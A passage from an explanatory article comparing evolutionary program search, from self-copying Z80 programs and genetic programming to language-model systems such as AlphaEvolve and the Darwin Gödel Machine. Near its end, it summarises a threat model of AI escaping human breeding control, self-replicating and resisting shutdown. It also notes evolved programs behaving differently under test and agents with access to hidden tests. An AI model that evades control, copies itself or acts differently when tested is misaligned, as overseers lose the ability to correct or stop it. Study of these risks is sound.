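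In every epoch, each program has a 1 in 64 chance of a random change to one byte. The software then pairs each program with a partner, usually a neighbour on the niche's grid but 5 per cent of the time a program from anywhere in the population. It tests the first program in each pair on three random inputs between 0 and 15. If that program gets all three right, the two programs run together with probability 1, minus a small energy charge. If it fails, they run together with probability 0.3. Running the pair can overwrite either program, as in the BFF soup. Solving the task only makes the pair more likely to run, so a program that solves it but has no copying code leaves no descendants.

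Over a million epochs, self-replication and task-solving consistently emerged together. The first copiers had no loops. They loaded two bytes at a time and pushed them into the partner's memory, and the code for this filled all 32 bytes of a program. The number of solved tasks fell as these copiers spread, because they had no room for arithmetic and overwrote programs that could do it. The number rose again when shorter copiers, built around the block-copy instruction LDIR, replaced them.

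An LDIR copier can take up as few as four of a program's 32 bytes, in which case a random change to one byte misses the copying code 28 times out of 32. The earlier copiers had no bytes to spare. In 100 trials per design, LDIR copiers survived mutation best. This advantage let them win even without tasks, but they won considerably faster when tasks rewarded programs for using the free bytes. Copiers had more opportunities to spread in the runs without tasks, because every chosen pair could interact, so a lack of opportunity doesn't explain the slower change in those runs.

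When the team disabled LDIR and two related instructions, programs evolved a loop around LDD, an instruction that copies one byte at a time. The example the team used for testing takes 11 bytes. LDD copiers consistently took over when there were tasks, though much more slowly than LDIR copiers. Without tasks, they had not fully taken over after 10 million epochs.

### What an energy charge changes

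The energy charge reduces a successful program's chance of interacting to

1 − C × k/512,

where k is the average number of instructions it runs per test input, up to a limit of 512, and C sets the size of the charge. At the usual setting of C = 0.3, a solver that never stops has a chance of 0.7, while one that stops after 20 instructions has a chance of 0.99. Evolved programs consistently used the HALT instruction to stop once they had the answer. Higher charges led to shorter runs but did not change how often programs solved the tasks.

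A minority of programs evolved to stop during the test but not during interaction, when stopping could prevent them from copying themselves. Their behavior depended on a register that holds the input during the test and is always zero during interaction. Some evolved programs also skipped copying during the test. In two examples, the bytes of the copy instruction serve as part of another instruction during the test. When the register is zero, the program jumps to a slightly different starting point, and the same bytes make it copy itself.

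Skipping a copy saves 32 to 46 instructions, which raises the chance of interacting by less than 3 percentage points at the usual penalty per instruction. Stopping can raise it by almost 30 percentage points. This probably explains why nearly all lineages found the simple solution and few found the more elaborate one. The elaborate solution became more common as the penalty rose.

### Why linked niches succeeded where isolated ones failed

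No population solved anything beyond linear tasks when programs could interact only within their own niche. Solutions to the harder tasks were less common when 50 per cent of pairings drew a partner from the whole population than when 5 per cent did. A likely reason is that, at 50 per cent, programs good at one task kept overwriting those good at another.

Cicala and colleagues tested whether the isolated niches had been too small by giving each task its own population of 524,288 programs, 32 times as many as in a niche. These populations still solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest. Giving programs partial credit for coming close to the right number made no significant difference.

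A score for partial success speeds up evolution only if programs that score better are also fewer mutations away from a full solution. Avida's rewards for simpler functions were decisive, and those functions required code that EQU could reuse. The graded score rewarded progress but didn't help. Under such a score, a program that always outputs a number near the right one may earn part of the reward without containing any code that helps with the exact answer.

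Linked niches provide usable intermediate steps because a program that solves an easy task can enter a niche with a harder one and multiply there. Cicala and colleagues recorded which solved niche each lineage had most recently come from and found that solutions to hard tasks tended to descend from solutions to particular easier tasks. They acknowledge that these records show where replicating programs came from but not which niche contributed the code for the solution.

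They therefore tested whether the most common line of descent was a good order for learning the tasks. In one set of runs, the whole population worked through n, n² and n³ before moving on to sums of these terms. In another, it followed the recorded line of descent from 2n to n² + n, 2n² + n and then n³ + n² + n. Populations that followed the line of descent did markedly better on quadratic and cubic tasks.

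The order of tasks that looks simplest to a person may not be the easiest for these programs. One evolved 8-byte solution for n² + n adds n to itself in a loop that runs n + 1 times. A similar solution for n² needs an extra subtraction and takes 9 bytes. Linked niches spare the experimenter from choosing an order, but someone must still supply a set of tasks that includes useful intermediate ones.

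In a larger experiment with 64 niches, a program evolved that computed n^6 + n² + n exactly (apart from discarding multiples of 256) and still copied itself, all in 32 bytes. Instead of calculating each power separately, it used the nested form

n × (1 + n × (1 + n^4)),

which needs only one running total. Changing a single byte made it compute a polynomial of degree 14. One such program shows that the search can reach compact solutions to harder tasks, though not how often it does.

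### The price of evolving one's own copying

Cicala and colleagues also ran the 32 niches with copying built in, so that the software overwrote the second program of a pair with an exact copy of the first. They completed 2,000 runs of each kind.

| Tasks | Solved with evolved copying | Solved with built-in copying |
|---|---|---|
| 18 linear | In most runs | In most runs |
| 10 quadratic | About 50–60 per cent of runs | More than 96 per cent on average |
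| 4 cubic | 3.8–7.0 per cent | 21.0–30.8 per cent |

Built-in copying made cubic solutions about five times as common. It left all 32 bytes free for arithmetic and removed copying errors. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages. Programs that had to evolve their own copying reached the same tasks from a wider range of earlier tasks, but this variety did not make them more successful.

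The Z80 runs were also much longer than the Avida runs. A million Z80 epochs contain on the order of 10^11 pairings. At roughly 100 instructions per pairing, that is 10^13 instructions, about a thousand times as many as in one run of the EQU experiment. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the Z80 programs had to evolve replication from random bytes and worked on 32 tasks at once, while the Avida programs inherited a working copying loop.

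## How fast is genetic programming when a person sets the goal?

Built-in copying made cubic solutions more common in the Z80 soup. Genetic programming normally has built-in copying, so its results measure how fast a search reaches a goal that a person has set, not how fast self-maintenance evolves.

### Evolving a formula

Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, used a standard exercise: find a formula that matches x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² at 48 points between −1 and 1. Each candidate is a tree. Its inner nodes add, subtract, multiply or divide, and its leaves are x or one of 250 constants. The search works as follows:

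1. The software generates 4,000 random trees, each two to six levels deep.
2. It runs every tree on all 48 points. A tree's score is its average distance from the correct values.
3. To choose a parent, it draws seven trees at random and takes the one with the smallest error.
4. It makes a child by crossover, which means copying one parent and replacing a random part of the copy with a random part of a second parent.
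5. Once there are 4,000 children, they replace the old population, and the software returns to step 2.

Many systems also use mutation, but Langdon and Banzhaf used only crossover.

The tree (x − x·x·x) · x has nine nodes and computes x² − x⁴, with an average error of 0.057 over the whole interval. If two copies of this tree become parents, crossover has a one in nine chance of replacing the final x in the first copy and a one in nine chance of picking x − x·x·x from the second to put there. One in 81 such crossovers therefore produces (x − x·x·x)², which is exactly the target. If the population consisted only of this tree, about 49 of the 4,000 children would match the target exactly.

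Getting that far is harder because a partly correct formula can score worse than one with no correct terms. The formula x² is one of the target's three terms, but its average error is 0.257. A tree that always returns zero has an average error of only 0.076, so selection favors it.

Selection is also fast. Each generation uses 8,000 draws of seven trees to choose parents, so the best tree in the population becomes a parent about 14 times. In nine of ten runs, the best tree came within 0.01 of the target at all 48 points, and in the tenth at 47. Langdon and Banzhaf planned 10,000 generations, or 40 million programs per run, but every run stopped early because a tree reached the limit of 15 million nodes, although the exact formula fits in 15 nodes.

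### Speeds on a standard set of programming tasks

A formula has no loops, text or lists. To test ordinary programming, researchers use PSB2, a set of 25 tasks from coding competitions and programming courses. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025) reports runs on these tasks with PushGP, a system that evolves programs in a language designed for the purpose. Each run had a population of 1,000 programs and lasted up to 1,200 generations, so it tested at most 1.2 million programs. A run succeeded if it found a program that was right on all 200 training examples and on 2,000 further examples.

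In 100 runs per task, PushGP solved 17 of the 25 tasks at least once. It solved only five of them in more than half the runs. Dividing the number of programs tested by the number of successes gives the price of a solution:

| Task | Successful runs out of 100 | Programs tested per success, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Fizz Buzz (replace certain multiples with words) | 82 | 1.5 million |
| Fuel Cost (a sum over a list, with rounding) | 56 | 2.1 million |
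| Greatest common divisor | 14 | 8.6 million |
| Camel Case (join hyphenated words, with capitals) | 1 | 120 million |
| Vector Distance | 0 | No success in 120 million |

The figures are upper limits because a run can stop as soon as it succeeds. The figures for the rarest successes are very uncertain because they rest on a single run. A programmer would find most of these tasks easy, yet the figures for them differ by a factor of 80 or more.

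The number of solved tasks has not risen lately. Hernandez and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Helmuth and Spector also solved 17 with the same selection method. Hernandez's team gave the same training examples to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, which solved 15 tasks in 100 single attempts at each. That comparison leaves out the enormous amount of computing used to train the model.

### Selecting parents case by case

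PushGP chooses parents by lexicase selection, which compares programs on one test case at a time instead of adding up their errors. For each parent, it puts the test cases in a random order, keeps only the programs that do best on the first case, then keeps the best of those on the second, and continues until one program is left.

Suppose a program fails 180 of 200 cases but solves 20 that no other program can. Selection by total score would almost never choose it, because its total is poor. Under lexicase selection, one of its 20 cases comes first in a tenth of the orderings, and the program is then selected immediately. It therefore supplies at least a tenth of all parents, and its rare ability can spread to programs that are good at other cases.

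Lexicase selection can greatly increase the success rate. *Artificial selection methods from evolutionary computing show promise for directed evolution* compares several ways of choosing parents for programs that have to perform 22 functions. With lexicase selection, 47 of 50 runs produced a program that performed all 22. Always choosing the programs with the highest totals succeeded in one run of 50, and the other methods never did. The task suits lexicase selection well because a program can gain the functions one at a time.

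On PSB2, standard lexicase selection solved 13 tasks in Helmuth and Spector's study. The variant that solved 17 uses a random quarter of the training cases in each generation. With 200 cases, a run of 1,200 generations then executes programs

1,000 × 1,200 × 50 = 60 million times,

which would pay for only 300 generations with the full set. Much of the gain probably comes from testing four times as many programs, each less thoroughly.

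### Evolving learning algorithms

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) set the more ambitious goal of evolving programs that learn. Each candidate program has three parts. Setup fills a small memory with starting values, Predict computes an answer for one example, and Learn receives the correct answer and changes the memory. The team supplied 65 operations on numbers, vectors and matrices, all from school-level mathematics and none involving derivatives. The software repeatedly drew ten programs at random, made a mutated copy of the best and deleted the oldest program in the population.

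Programs that learn are rare in this space. On the easiest task, fitting a linear relation, about one random program in 10 million did better than a hand-written method, even though the team had fixed the programs' length and allowed only the necessary operations. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this task. Its advantage grew on harder tasks, and random search found nothing on data with a non-linear relation.

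Evolution did find a solution there. The team generated data with a small neural network and asked for a program that could learn to imitate many such networks, each with different weights (the numbers that determine a network's output). The search produced a two-layer network and backpropagation, which traces an error backwards through the layers to work out how each weight should change. This is an impressive rediscovery because backpropagation is the basis of modern neural-network training.

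But the team had prepared the ground thoroughly. It had fixed the length of all three parts and allowed only operations that appear in a two-layer network trained this way, three for Predict and eight for Learn. For the 12 instructions in these two parts, this leaves

3³ × 8⁹ ≈ 3.6 × 10⁹

choices of operation. With the 58 operations that the team allowed in its next experiment, there would have been 58¹² ≈ 1.4 × 10²¹, or 400 billion times as many.

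The next experiment also let the programs change length and started from empty ones. Their task was to tell two kinds of small image apart. Each of the 20 searches ran for five days on 10,000 processor cores, or about 137 years of computing on a single core. Real and colleagues put the speed at 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second per core, which implies

10,000 × 432,000 s × 2,000 to 10,000 ≈ 9 × 10¹² to 4 × 10¹³ programs

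per search, at least 7 million times as many as in a PushGP run. The software did not evaluate all of them fully. It recognised programs that behaved like earlier ones and reused their scores, and it abandoned poor learners early.

In 13 of the 20 searches, the evolved program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of image classes that the search had not used. After tuning, the best program classified 84.1 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 82.2 per cent for the network. The program contained several techniques that researchers had already invented, such as adding noise to the input and combining the weights from successive training steps.

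Even here, people supplied a lot. The software already included the loop that fed examples to Predict and Learn, so no program had to evolve it. The search used images compressed from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. Before using an evolved program on full-size images, the team had to read its code and separate out settings that happened to work only on the compressed ones.

Results also depended heavily on computing power. In a simplified version of the experiment, 53 per cent of searches on 1,000 cores beat the plain network, compared with 10 per cent on 100 cores and none of 100 searches on 10 cores. Without the team's four improvements to the search method, which included skipping duplicates and exchanging programs between cores, none of the searches on 1,000 cores succeeded.

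### Runs of a million generations

Most genetic programming runs end after a few hundred or thousand generations. Langdon and Banzhaf wanted to know whether programs would keep improving, as the bacteria in Richard Lenski's laboratory have for more than 70,000 generations. They ran the search for the sixth-degree formula for up to a million generations, and their trees grew to almost 400 million nodes. The software used 48 threads and evaluated 16 test points at once, which let it reach 139 billion operations per second on one server.

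To reach a million generations, they reduced the population to 48 trees. A full run therefore tests only 48 million programs, about four times as many as one Avida run in the EQU experiment. The median run took 39 hours, enough for at most about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations at top speed. About half the nodes in such a tree are leaves, so roughly 10¹⁶ of those operations are arithmetic on real numbers. This is one of the few evolutionary experiments whose computation can naturally be measured in FLOP. Seven of the 11 runs ran out of memory before reaching a million generations.

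In the ten runs with 4,000 trees, which give the clearest record of improvement, the best error typically fell more than a thousand times over several thousand generations. Improvements became smaller and less frequent but usually continued until near the end of a run. By then, the average error was mostly below 0.0001, so further progress had little practical value.

*A Trillion Genetic Programming Instructions per Second* (Langdon, 2022) reports a further increase in speed, with one run averaging the equivalent of 1.1 trillion operations per second and a median of 0.65 trillion across runs. The software skipped most of those operations because a child program differs only slightly from its parent, so it could reuse the parent's results wherever the child's were the same. In *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming* (2026), Langdon evolved plain sequences of instructions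 to predict a chaotic series of numbers. These runs reached 100,000 generations and programs of 4 million instructions, and typically still produced hundreds of improvements in their later stages.

### Why evolved programs fill up with useless code

Bloat is growth in program size without a matching gain in performance. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017) measured it on a logic task with six inputs, where two inputs determine which of the other four the program should output. After 400 generations, one typical program that solved the task perfectly had 15,495 instructions, of which only 111 affected its output. By generation 4,000, the trees in that population ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, but their working code occupied the same region of at most 721 nodes around the root.

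Crossover favours this growth. If 500 of a tree's 1,000 nodes matter, crossover hits one of them half the time and may ruin the child. In a tree of 100,000 nodes with the same 500, it hits one only once in 200 attempts. The larger tree performs no better, but more of its children work. In a typical run, 90 per cent of the damaged children came from first parents smaller than average. Selection removed these children, and average size slowly rose.

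This is made worse because the search system copies the programs, so useless code doesn't slow their reproduction as it can for a digital organism that copies itself. A tree of a million nodes gets as many children as a tree of a hundred nodes with the same score, unless the experimenter penalises size.

Langdon suggested a loose limit. Once trees are so large that crossover damages fewer than one child per generation, selection no longer has anything to remove and size drifts at random. This should happen at a tree size of about

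population size × size of the working code,

or 500 × 497 ≈ 250,000 nodes for this task. For populations of 50, the same rule predicts about 25,000. In ten such runs, each with up to 100,000 generations, the median tree size was 42,507, although individual trees reached millions of nodes. The rule seems to get the rough size right but not the swings.

Bloat also makes the search take longer. In one run on the sixth-degree formula, program size grew roughly as the number of generations to the power 1.2. If every node has to run, the exponent for total computation is about 2.2, so doubling the number of generations takes about 4.6 times as much computation.

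### Why deep changes have no effect

In a large tree, a change far from the root has to pass through many operations before it reaches the output, and each of them can cancel it. An AND node, for example, outputs 0 whenever its second input is 0, whatever the first input is. If a change is 20 AND nodes below the root, and the second input to each node is 1 half the time, the change reaches the root in about one case in 2²⁰, or a million. Even with 64 test cases, only about one such change in 16,000 would alter any of the outputs that selection depends on.

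The same loss can be expressed as information. Over 64 test cases, an input that is 1 in half of them carries 64 bits. An AND of two different inputs is 1 in only a quarter of the cases, so its output carries

−64 × (¼ log₂ ¼ + ¾ log₂ ¾) ≈ 51.9 bits.

No operation can restore information that an earlier one has lost. After enough levels, a subtree's output can be the same for every test case, and nothing below that point affects the program's output. In Langdon's runs, such constant subtrees surrounded the working code and protected it from crossover.

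Arithmetic loses information too. *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2022) shows an evolved program for Fibonacci numbers in which adding 1 to a value at the bottom of the tree changed nothing beyond the next function up. The evolved trees are shaped roughly like random ones, whose depth is about √(2π × size), so a tree of 400 million nodes is about 50,000 levels deep and most of its code is far from the output.

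This helps explain why improvement slows. Crossover in a huge tree nearly always alters code where changes don't affect fitness, so most children behave exactly like their parents. In a 2024 talk, Langdon proposed building evolving systems from many small, shallow trees, so that most changes have a measurable effect. The proposal follows from the analysis, but someone would still have to show that shallow trees can combine into something complex.

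### A running time that someone has proved

Mathematicians can prove how long genetic programming takes on very simple problems. One of these is MAJORITY, where each leaf of a tree is one of n variables or its negation. A variable earns a point if it appears at least once and at least as often as its negation. The search keeps a single tree and makes a mutated copy by inserting, deleting or replacing leaves. The copy replaces the original if it scores higher, or if it scores the same and is no larger. The size rule controls bloat.

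*Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) gives the expected number of programs tested before every variable has its point as

Θ(T + n log n),

where T is the number of leaves in the starting tree and Θ means "proportional to, for large problems". The search may have to delete surplus leaves from the starting tree, which accounts for T. The other term comes from finding missing variables. If k of the n are missing, a random insertion supplies one of them with a chance of about k/n, so the wait is about n/k steps. Adding up these waits from k = n down to 1 gives about n × ln n. For 100 variables and a starting tree of 1,000 leaves, the two terms come to about 1,500, which the true number exceeds or falls short of by some constant factor.

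The trees in MAJORITY process no input and have no loops. The problem is easy because each variable adds its point to the score separately, wherever it is in the tree. In backpropagation, by contrast, a line that computes part of an error is useless until other lines use it.

A small change to the problem can overturn the result. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) covers a version in which a variable has to outnumber its negation by a fixed margin. With a margin of two, the search failed in every experiment with bloat control but succeeded in a reasonable time without it. The first extra leaf makes the tree larger without earning a point, so bloat control rejects it before a second can be added. Bloat control made the search faster on another variant, which requires a two-thirds majority. A guarantee for programs in general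 would also have to cover tasks where partial solutions earn nothing, such as EQU without the simpler rewards.

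## Does a language model make evolutionary search faster?

Random mutation and crossover change a program without regard to what its code does, so most changes break it or have no effect. A language model learns to predict text from huge collections of human writing and code, and it can propose changes that make sense. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, credit Joel Lehman and colleagues with first showing, in 2023, that evolution with such changes can solve tasks unlike those in the model's training data. The search still works much like genetic programming:

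1. The software picks a program from an archive of earlier ones.
2. It sends the program to a language model, often with other good programs and their scores, and asks for an improvement.
3. It runs the new program and scores it with a test that a person supplied.
4. It adds the new program to the archive if the program scores well or differs from the others in a useful way.

MAP-Elites, one method for step 4, sorts programs into cells by behavior and keeps only the best program in each. A mediocre program survives if no better program falls in its cell, so the search can still build on it.

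### Where the better changes come from

Suppose a solution requires 15 improvements in a fixed order, and each proposed change has probability q of being the next one needed. The search then tests 15/q programs on average, which is 15 million if q is one in a million and 1,500 if q is one in a hundred.

In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) give an example of a change that a language model might propose, replacing `adam(learning_rate)` with `adamw(learning_rate, weight_decay=1e-4)`. Adam is a standard method for training neural networks, and AdamW is a variant that also keeps the network's weights small. The change adds 20 characters. Typing 20 characters at random from the 95 on a keyboard would produce them once in about 4 × 10^39 attempts. Genetic programming does far better because it works with whole operations, but someone first has to put AdamW on its list of operations.

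The language model can propose AdamW because people invented it, named it and used it in code that became training data. Much of the gain in speed therefore comes from earlier work by human programmers. Selection still determines which proposals survive, but it is only partly responsible for the result. In Avida, by contrast, new code comes from random copying errors, so any useful order in it comes from selection.

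### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's system for improving algorithms. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the results. Two Gemini models then propose changes. The faster one produces many candidates, and the stronger one occasionally suggests better ones. Tests of increasing difficulty can eliminate poor candidates early.

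AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method of this kind, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, needs 49. AlphaEvolve found the new method indirectly, by starting with a standard program that searches for such methods and improving it through 15 changes. Novikov and colleagues also tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75 per cent of them and found a better one on about 20 per cent.

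According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals from its language model, whereas their earlier system, FunSearch, used millions. AlphaEvolve's stronger models probably account for part of this reduction, since it did better as the model improved in tests with different language models. But AlphaEvolve also gives its models much more feedback and can spend hours testing a candidate, while FunSearch needed tests that took at most 20 minutes on one processor.

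A search that tests fewer candidates does not necessarily use less computing, because each test can take longer. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 compute-hours to test each candidate. At that rate, 5,000 candidates would take 57 years of computing. One AutoML-Zero search used the equivalent of about 137 years of computing on a single core to go through trillions of programs.

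Google has since turned AlphaEvolve into a commercial service. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for cloud customers in December 2025, and the service became generally available in July 2026. Other groups have built similar open-source systems. One of them, described in *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. It also beat two other open-source systems on six of nine problems when all three had the same budget.

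### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolves coding agents, programs that let a language model run commands and edit files. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes instead of requiring this proof.

The run started with one simple agent. In each iteration, the software chose a parent from the archive of agents, and a separate language model read the log of a task the parent had failed and suggested one improvement. The parent then made that change to its own code to produce a child. The software tested the child on coding tasks and added it to the archive if it could still edit code. The language model inside the agents never changed, so only the code around it evolved.

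An agent's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where a is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solved half the tasks and had nine working children got a weight of 0.05. One that solved only a fifth and had none got almost the same, 0.047. Weak agents therefore kept a realistic chance of leaving descendants, which let the search recover from changes that first lowered the score.

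The search produced 80 new agents in 80 iterations. The best agent solved 50 per cent of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the tasks used during the search and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. Part of the larger gain on the tasks used during the search probably came from choosing the best of many agents on a small sample.

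Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the agents barely improved. Self-modification mattered less, since the system still achieved about 60 per cent of the full gain when the first agent made every change. On Polyglot, three repeats of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is probably not just luck.

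But the full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, while the runs without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000 each. In the full run, 51.3 per cent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent in each of the other two. More of its agents therefore went on to the longer tests, which probably explains part of the extra cost.

The best human-designed open-source agent checked by the benchmark's maintainers scored 51 per cent on the same 200 tasks. It used the same language model, so evolution roughly equalled the work of human engineers in this case. Some of the evolved code also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5 per cent and the original agent scored 19 per cent. However, the agent evolved on Polyglot gained little more than one percentage point with each of the two other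 models that Zhang and colleagues gave it.

Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had checked that its tasks were solvable, but an audit published by OpenAI in February 2026 found faults in the benchmark. The audit covered 138 tasks that models often failed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that at least 59.4 per cent of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had encountered some of the problems in training. These faults make the 50 per cent score a poor measure of absolute ability, but they matter less when comparing the first and last agents, which used the same language model.

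The experiment also had a possible leak, because the model that suggested improvements could read the hidden tests for the failed task. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign that agents had memorised solutions to particular tests.

The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive were fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides the search with a measure computed over an agent's whole line of descent. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes another successor, Hyperagents, that makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too.

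### Digital Red Queen

Digital Red Queen uses a language model to evolve programs, called warriors, that compete in the game Core War. It is named after the Red Queen hypothesis, the idea in biology that species must keep adapting just to keep up with one another.

Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to write and change the warriors, and MAP-Elites to decide which ones to keep. At each step of a battle, the surviving warriors share a fixed number of points, so a warrior scores more by staying alive and by eliminating others. For example, if a warrior eliminates its only opponent halfway through and survives to the end, it scores 1.5 and the opponent scores 0.5.

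The first experiment evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones, with 1,000 iterations per opponent. Together, the evolved warriors beat 89.1 per cent of the human-written warriors and beat or tied with 96.3 per cent. But most were specialists, and the average evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent.

Without evolution, a warrior written by the model beat 1.7 per cent of the human-written ones on average. Picking the best of eight attempts produced a set of warriors that together beat 22.1 per cent. Evolution had 1,000 attempts per opponent, so this comparison favours it and doesn't show how well 1,000 independent attempts would have done. Still, the model's poor first attempts suggest that much of the improvement came from selection. Kumar and colleagues say that Redcode, the language of Core War, is rare in training data, so the model had less human knowledge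 to draw on.

In the second experiment, each new warrior had to compete with the champions of earlier rounds. Kumar and colleagues ran the experiment 96 times from different starting warriors. As the rounds went on, new champions on average beat or tied with more human-written warriors unseen during evolution. One evolved warrior beat about 80 per cent of them. Champions from separate runs also became slightly more alike in behaviour, while their code stayed as varied as before.

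Testing new warriors against up to ten earlier champions, instead of only the latest one, reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, by 77 per cent. Replacing the MAP-Elites archive with a single cell made results worse. Larger language models did not significantly improve results in preliminary tests, although they helped in AlphaEvolve.

Kumar and colleagues don't report what their runs cost, but the computation used by the simulations can be estimated. Each battle result is an average over 20 simulations of up to 80,000 steps, and each warrior executes one instruction per step. A battle between two warriors therefore takes at most 3.2 million instructions, or 3.2 billion for 1,000 candidates. That upper limit is about a third of the instructions in the Avida run used to compare the clocks, although the Avida run tested 12,000 times as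 many programs.

### How many candidates the model saves

Searches that use a language model test far fewer programs than most searches by random change:

| Search | Source of changes | Programs tested |
|---|---|---|
| Avida, one EQU run | Copying errors | About 12 million |
| PushGP, one run | Random changes | Up to 1.2 million |
| AutoML-Zero, one large search | Random mutation | About 10^13 |
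| FunSearch | Small language models | Millions |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 models | Thousands |
| Digital Red Queen, one opponent | GPT-4.1 mini | 1,000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, one run | Agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80 |

These figures do not measure how much a language model speeds up the search, because the tasks and starting points differ. AutoML-Zero's large search started with empty programs, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine started with a working agent. A fair test would give random mutation and a language model the same starting program, task and amount of computing. Kumar and colleagues say that their system could run with random mutation instead, but they report no such run.

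The number of programs tested is also a less useful measure here than in earlier experiments, because it leaves out the computing used to train the language model and the cost of each call to it. The Darwin Gödel Machine spent about $275 per new agent, including the tests. At that price, testing as many candidates as one Avida run does would cost $3.3 billion. A search this expensive is practical only if a large share of the changes are useful.

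### Are these agents self-maintaining?

None of these systems maintains itself without outside help. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to reproduction, since each parent edits its own code to make a child. An agent that can no longer edit code leaves no descendants, like a digital organism with a broken copying loop. But the surrounding software stores every working agent in an archive where nothing damages or overwrites it, so agents persist without doing anything.

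The agents don't have to earn their resources either. Better agents generally cost more to run, but the formula for choosing parents doesn't include this cost. People supplied the goal, the language model, the machines and the money, and set the search to run for 80 iterations.

AlphaEvolve produces algorithms, not agents that act on their own. Its users also do much of the work of directing the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months refining the goals they gave it, because they discovered some requirements only after seeing the first results.

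Digital Red Queen's warriors have to survive attacks. The best ones ran many processes at once, so stopping one process did not stop the warrior, and some also copied themselves around the memory. This is resistance to damage, the second degree of self-maintenance, but it lasts only as long as a battle, which is at most 80,000 steps. After the battle, the software selects which warriors to keep.

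Researchers have also run laboratory tests of whether AI agents can copy themselves.

### The "evolvable AI" argument

In *Evolvable AI: Threats of a New Major Transition in Evolution* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry and his co-authors argue that AI systems may soon evolve in the Darwinian sense. A major transition is a change in what kind of thing evolves, such as the origin of complex cells. Seven or eight have occurred in nearly four billion years, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026).

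The paper's abstract, quoted in The Living Library, lists developments that push AI towards open-ended evolution, including evolutionary search for prompts and models, agents that reward or deploy themselves, and AI that writes code for robots and software. Szathmáry and his co-authors treat these as possible steps towards evolution in a new medium.

Their argument depends on whether people choose which variants get copied. In breeding they do, as farmers do with livestock. In an open ecosystem, variants copy themselves and compete for resources, so the ones that copy themselves best spread, whether or not people want them. According to Stuff, the researchers accept that controlling AI evolution as breeders do would make catastrophe less likely, but warn that evolving AI could escape that control, as domestic animals can turn feral.

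They also expect AI to evolve in ways that animals cannot. A language model could predict which ability it needs to survive and replicate, then find code for that ability and add it to itself. Bacteria do something similar when they take up genes from other bacteria, but they cannot choose the genes they need. Choosing its own changes would give an escaped system the same advantage that a language model gives AlphaEvolve, since it would not have to wait for a lucky mutation. To reduce the danger, they propose restricting replication, treating model variants like genetic material and changing selection pressures so that they do not favor deception.

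The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a different possibility, that humans and AI may become parts of a single evolutionary individual. It cites people's growing dependence on AI as an early sign. Hochberg, one of the researchers who proposed the idea, calls such a transition "neither unusual nor necessarily threatening" in heise online's *Research*.

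The main weakness of the "evolvable AI" argument is that the evolutionary systems described here are all examples of breeding. They show that selection can improve AI when people pay for the computing and define success, but not that AI can sustain its own evolution once people stop doing so. Tierra's programs could evolve without a score because the software supplied their memory and running time. An escaped AI agent would have to find machines able to run a large language model and keep access to them while people tried to shut it down.

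This objection applies to present systems but does not rule out the change that Szathmáry and his co-authors fear. Breeding could produce the abilities an agent needs to keep running without a breeder, since programming skill is useful both for the tasks people set and for copying software to new machines. Restricting replication would help keep useful agents from becoming independent.

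## Why do long evolutionary runs stop producing new things?

People who fear "evolvable AI" fear open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that keeps producing new adaptations. Life on Earth has done this for billions of years. Digital populations usually evolve quickly at first, but later new adaptations become rare or only replace old ones.

### Novelty, complexity and adaptation

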